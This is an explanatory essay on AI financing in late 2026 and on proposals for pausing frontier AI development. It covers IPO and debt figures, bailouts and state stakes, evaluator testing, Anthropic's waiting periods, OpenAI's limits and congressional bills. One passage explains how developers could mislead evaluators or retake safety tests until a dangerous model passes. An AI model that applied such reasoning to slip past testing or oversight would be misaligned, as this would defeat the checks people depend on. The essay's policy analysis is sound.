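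Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. On November 19, the first day of trading, they opened about a third higher, at $111.50, which put the company on course for a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offer price therefore valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, much as the cautious investors had suggested.

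Borrowing seems to have recovered too. In June Morgan Stanley forecast more than $570 billion of AI debt for 2026, according to Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. By late November one market estimate put the total at $599 billion. If that estimate used the bank's definition of AI debt, companies had borrowed another $133 billion since the end of September, at about three times September's monthly rate. Definitions vary, though, and the Federal Reserve's measure had already passed $680 billion in October.

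### What slowed down

RegLayer, a company that collects regulatory data, counted at least 47 large data center projects in 2026 that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked. Analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of planned American data center capacity credible. Parekh, who relays both figures from the Financial Times, also describes obstacles that had little to do with money. More than 1,000 American communities had tried to restrict AI infrastructure that year, and utility regulators were refusing to connect projects that did not supply their own power.

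The causes are hard to separate, as they were for the nuclear reactors that utilities cancelled after 1974. Nscale, a neocloud planning its own stock market listing, had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, of the nearly 500,000 it had planned. In October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out as the main customer for Nscale's first British data center, where the grid will probably not supply enough power until the 2030s. A builder can lose a customer because it lacks a power connection, and then find it harder to borrow without that customer. Electricity demand in the 1970s fell short of what utilities had expected, whereas AI companies' revenue was still growing fast.

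The companies that struggled to raise money had mostly promised far more than they had built. SB Energy, majority-owned by SoftBank, had not completed a single data center but needed $174 billion to fulfill its contracts, mostly with OpenAI. Firmus, an Australian company, sought a valuation of $30 billion after a year with $59 million in revenue.

| Company | What it wanted | What happened | Source |
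|---|---|---|---|
| Firmus | A listing at a $30 billion valuation | Withdrew it in October | Weber and colleagues |
| SB Energy | A listing at a $50 billion valuation | Put it on hold | Parekh |
| Nebius | About $250 billion for data centers | Had raised perhaps 20 percent | Parekh |
| OpenAI | $30 billion from private investors | Had raised $15 billion by November 12 | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Microsoft | $25 billion from bonds | Raised it in late October | Ma |
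| SpaceX | $40 billion of debt | Raised it in late October | Ma |
| Anthropic | A stock market listing | Raised $81.3 billion in November | Euronews |

Hyperscalers kept investing heavily. Before their third-quarter results, Morgan Stanley expected the six largest spenders to invest about $1.4 trillion in 2027, above the consensus of $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. In late October Alphabet, Meta and Amazon pressed on with very large spending plans, and Microsoft said its investment would accelerate. S&P expects Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027.

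S&P also expects Meta to spend $93 billion more than its operations bring in over those two years. In the week of the credit warning, Meta announced that it would raise $95 billion by selling shares, just enough to cover the gap. Shareholders had shown their displeasure by selling Alphabet shares, but neither company needed their permission to keep spending as long as it could raise money.

### Did the models stop improving?

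OpenAI and Anthropic have both published relevant figures. Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's record of pretraining loss on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions.

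Kaplan also published scores on an index combining many ability tests. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of the article, gives the scores of three models Anthropic had not released. The scores rose from 175.8 in August to 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. That is about 3.5 points a month, compared with 1.8 points a month between the models Anthropic released in February 2025 and June 2026. Internal and released models are not strictly comparable, but the scores show no sign of a slowdown during the squeeze.

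OpenAI's models were also improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains the evaluation group METR's finding that their pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Progress on broader measures of ability had not sped up nearly as much. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models' AI research skills were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

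These results provide little evidence about the effect of the squeeze, which had not yet had time to influence the models. Anthropic trained its November model on chips and in buildings paid for long before. A data center that builders could not borrow for in September 2026 would have opened in 2027 or later, so developers would not go without its computing power until then.

### How much progress depends on money

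If the squeeze had lasted, its effect would have depended on how much developers need additional computing power. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having exceeded that figure.

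A training run of that size is cheap for such a company. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, works at 40 percent of that speed in practice, and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent roughly 70 times as much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. Only an extreme shortage of capital would prevent it from training a model of this kind.

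Better algorithms also reduce the compute that developers need. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching the same level of ability takes about a sixth as much training compute each year as it did the year before. If a developer also quadruples its training compute every year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 24-fold annual increase in compute. If its compute then stopped growing but its algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would need about 21 months to make the progress it used to make in 12.

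But researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They use it to test ideas, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. Kaplan therefore still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A developer without more compute would miss part of the benefit of these algorithms. The 21 months in the example are therefore too optimistic.

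One way to estimate the effect is a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to study Anthropic. It makes the speed of software progress proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If research compute halves and labor stays the same, progress slows by 27 percent. If compute stays level for a year instead of quadrupling, progress at the end of that year is 54 percent as fast as it would have been. The effect could be larger, because AI systems now do part of the research labor and need compute to run. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share is less than half after accounting for the growth in research compute.

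Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a stronger effect. They study METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen a doubling time of four months to eight. Their result depends on assuming that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress and that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. They also fitted the model to the steady trends of 2019 to 2025, before the acceleration of 2026.

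In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15 percent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, a developer currently uses 64 percent of its compute for this research, so the limit would cut that amount by about three-quarters. By Greenblatt's formula, a cut of that size would roughly halve the speed of software progress. Nothing that happened in autumn 2026 reduced the compute used for capabilities research by nearly that much.

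### Slower, or more concentrated?

A capital shortage could slow the whole field because strong companies depend on weaker ones for computing power. CoreWeave's largest customers include Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and SB Energy has promised OpenAI most of its future capacity. If these builders cannot borrow, their customers will have less computing power than they planned. Anthropic has a $45 billion deal with Nscale and can leave if a large project in West Virginia falls behind. Leaving would protect Anthropic's money, but the company would still have to find the computing power elsewhere.

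The best-funded AI developers might well find more compute even if a financing squeeze slowed data center construction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that together they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If they use 40 percent and the world's total stops growing, they could still double their compute by outbidding other users until they had 80 percent. Only then would their growth depend on how fast the world built data centers. Until then, a shortage would fall mainly on smaller developers and other customers.

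Much of the autumn's evidence supports this second view, that a squeeze concentrates the field in fewer companies. Microsoft and SpaceX raised $65 billion in the week that OpenAI cut its target by $10 billion. Morgan Stanley considers the strongest hyperscalers largely unaffected by interest rates because they hold more cash than debt. The Bank of England found that weaker borrowers faced higher refinancing costs. Anthropic's compute spending was already quadrupling each year while OpenAI's tripled. The listing then gave Anthropic about five times as much new money as OpenAI had raised by mid-November.

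A squeeze that lasted several years could slow the leading developers too, although one that lasted a few months mostly weakened their competitors. The $81.3 billion would pay for two years of Anthropic's computing at the third-quarter rate. If the company's spending on computing kept quadrupling every year, the money would last less than a year without revenue. Alphabet's fall and the warning about Meta also suggest that shareholders and lenders would not finance growing deficits indefinitely.

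Investors worried about debt, unfinished buildings, interest rates and slow returns, all of which affect whether they will get their money back. They were trying to avoid failing projects, and did not choose among AI companies by how dangerous their models were. The developer that attracted the most money had some of the most capable models, so if more capable models are more dangerous, investors were giving the most money to a developer of some of the most dangerous ones.

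Anthropic postponed some of its work for reasons other than a lack of money. On November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. According to 机器之心, the company wanted to use the time to secure its models against theft and to study how to make them behave as intended.

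## Public money for AI companies: guarantees, equity stakes and bailouts

Borrowing became expensive for weaker AI companies in autumn 2026, but a government could reverse that by guaranteeing their loans, buying their shares or bailing them out. By early December the US government had announced no such deal with a frontier AI developer, though President Trump had said he might take stakes in some. Europe and China were already spending public money on AI.

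Each kind of support would change who can stop a project, and each could create a soft budget constraint in its own way.

| Form of support | Who could stop the spending | What would soften the budget constraint | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | The government, by refusing the next guarantee | Lenders get their money back even if the project fails | OpenAI and federal officials disowned the idea in November 2025 |
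| Equity stake | Other investors, or the government if it has enough votes | Officials may pay to protect the value of the shares | Trump said he might take stakes |
| Purchase contract | The agency that signed it | The government may come to depend on one supplier | Agencies already have contracts with AI companies |
| Public computing center | The governments that fund it | It creates jobs that politicians want to protect | Europe plans seven |
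| Rescue after a crash | Investors, but they have less reason to if they expect a rescue | Companies take more risk because they expect help | Congress has approved none |
| Outright ownership | The government alone | The owner can always tax or borrow to pay again | Trump ruled it out |

### The "backstop" of November 2025

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government could guarantee the financing of the company's data centers. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reports that when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied "Exactly". According to Storyboard18, she said a guarantee would lower interest rates and let OpenAI borrow more against the same assets. Late that night she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a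 backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*).

In a podcast interview released the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort". He later denied wanting guarantees for OpenAI's data centers and said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He made an exception for American chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees.

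David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one company failed, others would take its place (Tangermann, in *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Unnamed officials confirmed that the administration had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

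On October 27, nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI asked the government in writing to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers. Senator Elizabeth Warren cites the request in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). By her account, OpenAI also sought loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national security. Altman's denial covered only guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers, but a tax credit would also have moved part of their cost to taxpayers.

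Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House whether it planned a backstop and got no reply, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). A few weeks after promising no bailout, Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can’t afford to go backwards." This gave companies a reason to doubt his promise, though he did not withdraw it. Managers in Dewatripont and Maskin's model similarly doubt the funder's threat to stop funding.

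### What a guarantee would do

Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion to build a data center. The data center has a 70 percent chance of being worth $12 billion in a year and a 30 percent chance of being worth $4 billion. Its average value is $9.6 billion, less than it costs, so no lender should finance it at any interest rate.

If the government guarantees the loan, lenders take no risk and might charge 5 percent. They receive $10.5 billion whether the data center succeeds or fails. The owners keep $1.5 billion if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, so they gain $1.05 billion on average. Taxpayers pay $6.5 billion if it fails, an average loss of $1.95 billion. The guarantee makes both lenders and owners want a project that nobody would otherwise finance.

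A smaller guarantee could preserve lenders' caution. If the government covered half of any shortfall, lenders who wanted the same average return would charge about 16.5 percent interest, and the project would still go ahead. If the government covered only a quarter, they would need about 24 percent. The data center could not pay that even if it succeeded, so they would refuse to lend.

Guarantees can also save good projects when lenders are avoiding a whole industry, as they may have avoided some of the reactors cancelled after 1974. But officials would have to tell the good projects from the bad ones, and lenders with a full guarantee would, like the bondholders who paid for the Washington reactors, have little reason to help. A guarantee would also make stopping a project more expensive for the government, which would have to repay the lenders if it let the project fail.

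### Shares for the public

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and make Americans partners in the AI revolution. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made a similar case for public ownership (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). One proposal was a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Sanders wanted to go further and that Anthropic did not take part. Trump's stated aim was to make the public rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

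In July, reports emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The Financial Times reported that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 percent too (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

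In an interview published on October 1, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalize the AI companies but "might" take shares in them. He said the government had made about $60 billion from its 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Five percent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company accepted in November. Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, so the public would lose little if OpenAI failed. But they would also give the government very little power. Unlike a venture investor, the government would have no next payment to withhold, and it could not win many votes with a 5 percent stake.

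### Contracts and computing centers

A government that buys AI services supports the companies without owning them. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) describes federal contracts as a slow injection of cash that would cushion the industry in a crash. Contracts are the easiest form of support to end, because an agency can usually terminate them for convenience. They become harder to end if the agency cannot work without one company's models, and that company could then bargain for a subsidy, like the sole supplier in Segal's model. An agency can avoid this dependence by buying from several companies.

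Europe intends to pay for computing centers directly. In November 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said the Commission planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, shared between public and private partners, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*. The program would cost less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a year at its third-quarter rate, so it could not replace private investors in frontier AI. It could still last too long, because each center will have a host country with jobs to protect and chips that need regular replacement. The operators of a center that few developers use could therefore keep asking for more money.

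China supports its AI industry mainly through investment funds. It set up a 344 billion yuan state fund for the chip industry in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan fund for AI in 2025, and several city governments have bought shares in AI developers. Governments that own shares may want to protect a local company as well as earn a return, and that motive led the state firms Kornai studied to expect help. But companies that receive public money do not always come to expect this. France, for example, gave the reactor company Naarea a grant but did not later rescue it.

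### The argument over a rescue

The legal scholar Cheryl Block divides bailouts into overt ones, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that a covert AI bailout had begun by November 2026. They point to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate had passed and the House was considering. The bill contains no money for failing AI companies but would make data centers easier to build. *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (Raskin, 2026) makes the same charge. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also cite the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision to exempt some data center bonds from rules on repackaged debt.

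"Bailout" is too strong a word for a permit that a healthy company would want as much as a failing one. The two critics' example that matters more for safety is from November 12, when the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. They say this would protect AI developers whose systems hack others. A limit on liability removes part of a company's reason to avoid harming others, whereas cash helps it survive a failed investment. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies.

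Some public support might not need a new government decision. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that many firms that lend to AI projects have parent companies that also own life insurers. If bad loans bankrupted an insurer, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders. The AI companies would receive nothing, but their lenders would have less reason to be careful.

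Scherer also wrote the fullest case against a rescue, the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. He argues that AI is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that the collapse of technology companies would not spread the way a banking collapse does, and that governments have better ways to limit the damage. He adds that rescues encourage companies to take the same risks again.

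Scherer's claim about strategic importance is his weakest. He relied partly on AI companies' small revenues and on doubts about what their models could do, and both revenues and abilities have grown a great deal since he wrote. His other arguments do not depend on AI being useless, because companies with a valuable technology can still be badly run, and new owners can take them over.

Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University also opposes a rescue but is more worried about a crash spreading. He describes two hypothetical scenarios in *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026). In the milder one, the industry suffers most of the losses, and many neoclouds close. In the worse one, losses reach banks, insurers and pension funds, and businesses outside AI can't borrow. He cites an estimate that a fall as large as the dot-com crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Bessent dismissed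 the idea of such "systemic" risks in October, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026).

Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare before a crash, because it wrote its reforms after 2008 in a hurry. His main proposals are:

- Give companies no relief unless the public gets something of similar value in return, such as shares.
- Turn data centers that their owners have abandoned into a public cloud, and keep funding useful research that companies drop.
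- Ban suppliers from buying shares in their own customers, if such deals help cause the crash.
- Separate the ownership of AI models from the ownership of data centers, as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking.
- Expand unemployment insurance and create public jobs.

A government that bought data centers for a public cloud after a crash would not be rescuing investors if it paid only what the buildings were then worth. If investors had spent $10 billion on a data center and the government bought it for $3 billion, the investors would still lose $7 billion, and others would have reason to be careful.

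Supporters of public help also cite national security. Friar justified the backstop partly by the need to stay ahead of China, and a government might fear that a bankrupt developer would lose its researchers or sell its technology abroad. But chips, buildings and trained models survive bankruptcy, and WeWork kept renting out offices after its shareholders had lost their money. Security is therefore a reason for the government to vet the buyers, protect the models from theft and pay for the computing that the military needs, but it does not require the government to protect shareholders.

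Several writers expect a rescue anyway. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, thinks Washington will end up holding the risk of data center debt. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, warns conservatives that the government is drifting back to the "too big to fail" policy of 2008. Opposition from both left and right makes these forecasts less likely to come true. The Revolving Door Project (2026), in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, wants Democrats to rule out public funds under any circumstances. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that refusing a bailout would help the party win elections. That promise is easier to make before a crash, when nobody has yet lost a job or a pension.

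### Would a state shareholder restrain a company?

A government that owns shares in a company could learn more about it and might be able to appoint directors. If it also had a veto, it could block a dangerous project that other shareholders wanted. But the American plans reported so far were mostly about sharing AI's profits, and the US government's stake in Intel is a discouraging precedent. Under the terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

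The government would also gain when the company grew. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by a fifth, a 5 percent stake would lose $12.5 billion. The federal government already has this conflict of interest because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, and owning 5 percent of what remains would raise its share only to about 25 percent. But a stake has a price that officials can quote, as Trump did with Intel in an interview where he also repeated that regulation could put AI companies out of business.

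Trump has protected an AI company without taking a stake in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, over a personal scandal and returned 11 days later. Trump said he had "convinced" the board to take Huang back, and his administration was concerned that Huang's absence would hurt the United States in its technology race with China. The Washington Post reported that defense officials had considered using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board, which the Pentagon denies (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) presents the intervention as the first AI bailout, though it involved no public money. It also quotes Sanders, who wants public ownership, as saying that Big Tech's owners should pay for any rescue.

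A government that owned an AI company outright would have the legal power to stop its work. According to Feeley, Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, thinks AI developers should ask for government ownership because their potential liabilities are too large for private investors. But state control did not lead to a quick shutdown of the Superphénix or Monju reactors, and Japan gave up Monju only after making its regulator more independent. A public stake is therefore more likely to restrain an AI company if the officials who can halt its work do not answer to those who manage the shares.

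## Rules for stopping or redirecting AI development

The main objection to drawing lessons for AI from cancelled reactors and aircraft is that most of the projects governments and investors stopped were losing money or had little hope of making any, while frontier AI is growing and earning money. Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly in November. Congress has no appropriation to cut, and investors have no financial reason to leave, however dangerous the models become.

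A calculation supports the objection. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to build, earns $50 billion and has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage to other people. The expected external harm is $100 billion. Investors who ignore it gain $40 billion, but society as a whole loses $60 billion on average. If sales double, investors gain $90 billion and society still loses $10 billion. A rule based on financial losses would never stop this model, so the rule must be based on danger instead, as the limits on leaded gasoline eventually were.

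Shareholders may still tolerate a delay. Anthropic's shares rose on November 30, when it announced that it would postpone work on its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Parekh puts the rise at about 8 percent in early trading. But the company kept selling its existing models, so the delay cost it little immediate income.

The earlier cases remain useful because they show how a power to stop works, or fails, once somebody has it.

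### Tests and licenses

Venture investors release money in rounds, and a government could grant permission to train or sell an AI model in the same way. France funded the ASTRID reactor in stages and could therefore drop it cheaply. But venture investors usually test whether a product works, and an AI model that works better may also be more dangerous, so permission would have to depend on testing whether the model's safeguards hold.

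Some tests prove little, like the single deep dive that OceanGate's investors asked for, and companies can mislead their evaluators, as Theranos did. Allowing retakes also makes a test less reliable. If a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and a developer can make small changes and try five times, a dangerous model has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁵, assuming independent results). Examiners can lower that chance by changing the test each time and asking for evidence that the developer fixed the fault.

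A license lets a regulator act after a project has passed its tests. Losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more than its fine did, and California can now restrict part of a company's service without shutting down the rest. Licenses work badly when the government that grants them has already taken a side, as the French government had for Superphénix and the government of North Rhine-Westphalia had against Kalkar.

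A license to sell also does not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, even though thieves could steal the model or the developer could use it to help build a more dangerous successor. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, withdrawing the license will not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Exit clauses and termination costs

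Governments that develop a technology together can agree in advance on review dates, spending limits and what a partner owes if it leaves, all of which the Concorde treaty lacked. An agreement to limit AI needs different terms, because a country that leaves it is free to speed up. Such an agreement could let each country stop its own work at any time but require long notice before resuming it. If a country could gain a decisive lead in six months, three months' notice would be too short. Notice is also worthless if a government can resume in secret, so the other countries need a way to check whether it has. So far, the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes.

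A project is easier to stop if money has been set aside for closing it. If Monju's operator had saved for dismantling from the beginning, the Japanese government would not have had to find that money when it closed the reactor, and would have had less reason to put off the decision. An AI developer ordered to stop would still owe rent on its data centers, so it would have a strong reason to fight the order. It could reduce that cost by negotiating leases it can end early.

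A closure fund does harm if it also protects investors, as the private financing plan for Clinch River would have. A fund for AI could pay for severance, help for customers who must switch suppliers, and secure storage of the models, without compensating shareholders for their losses.

### Independent estimates and liability

Independent estimates, such as the Congressional Budget Office's for Clinch River, let legislators check what a project's supporters tell them. These estimates have less effect when ministers can hide them, as Edward Heath's ministers did with much of the advice on Concorde. Publishing the estimates would prevent that.

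Estimating the danger of an AI model is harder than estimating the cost of a reactor, because nobody has records of similar accidents. For the imaginary model above, one careful evaluator might put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 percent and another at 0.01 percent. The expected harm would be $100 billion by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. With a private gain of $40 billion, only the first estimate would justify stopping.

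Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes others, but only as much as it can afford. A developer worth $2 trillion that caused $100 trillion of damage could pay for only one-fiftieth of it. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, because an insurer would want to inspect the developer's safeguards before covering it, but no insurer could cover the largest disasters. Victims must also be able to prove who harmed them, which was nearly impossible for families poisoned by leaded gasoline.

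### Other work for staff and computers

Workers and their representatives have less reason to defend a project if the workers have other jobs to go to, as some of the staff of Argo and the nuclear aircraft program did. AI developers can redirect their resources more easily than reactor builders could, because the same chips can train a new model, test an existing one or serve customers.

Parekh reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to alignment (making models behave as intended), security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. But managers can reverse the move as easily as they made it. A data center can resume training models within days, whereas a reactor site takes years to rebuild. Some safety research also makes models more useful, so it can speed up the work it was meant to replace.

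### Amodei's plan

Amodei proposes a law requiring companies at or near the frontier to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the model. Evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, like the examiners who supervise banks. Parekh points out that the government could block internal training as well as a release, and calls this power close to a license to train.

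Under the plan, an agency could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. In September, Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power developers use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making their models safer.

The other trigger is automatic. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous, so officials could not delay the pause while they waited for evidence. But the law would need to define "significantly", or a developer could avoid the pause by improving its models in many small steps.

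Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving future models, though it can use it for safety work. The wait may lengthen (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and postponed training its next one from November to at least January. Amodei could extend that delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic decides how long they last, even though it would profit from ending them.

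The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he imagines that AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, though the real delay would be shorter because developers could continue their research with older models in the meantime.

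### OpenAI's limits

On the same day that Amodei published his proposal, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

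In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is easy to measure but, like pretraining loss, it misses much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable.

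Parekh notes that OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Each developer would decide for itself when to stop, and would gain by stopping later than its rivals. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But that pause was voluntary, and the proposal would not require OpenAI or any competitor to pause in future.

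### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, introduced in July, was meant to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on to the new one.

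Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organizations to check the models. If developers could choose and pay those organizations, strict ones would lose business.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use and before release. The commerce secretary could block releases that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities"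 and require human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research.

The secretary's emergency powers to halt work would begin almost immediately, but most of the SAFE Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in early 2027, developers would have until the second half of 2028 to comply. This timetable supports Amodei's complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI.

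A fourth bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Without that ability, a regulator's order to stop might achieve nothing.

| Proposal | Who could stop the work | Trigger | Who gains if they delay |
|---|---|---|---|
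| Amodei's plan | A government agency | Capability without matching safeguards, plus an automatic wait | Developers, and officials afraid of losing to China |
| Anthropic's own steps | Anthropic | A model that advances the frontier, or too little safety progress | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's limits | Each developer | A capability threshold reached without sufficient safeguards | Any developer trying to get ahead |
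| FRONTIER | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A finding that a model is dangerous | The model's developer |
| MONITOR | The same kind of regulator | None needed, as release requires approval | Competitors, while the model waits |
| SAFE | The commerce secretary and CAISI | Failing a safety standard, or unacceptable danger | Developers, and officials promoting the industry |

The default outcome matters as much as the trigger. If a regulator has to act to block a model, the developer can go ahead while the regulator hesitates. Under MONITOR, the model stays off the market during that time, which gives the developer a reason to supply evidence quickly. This can also hold back a safe and useful model.

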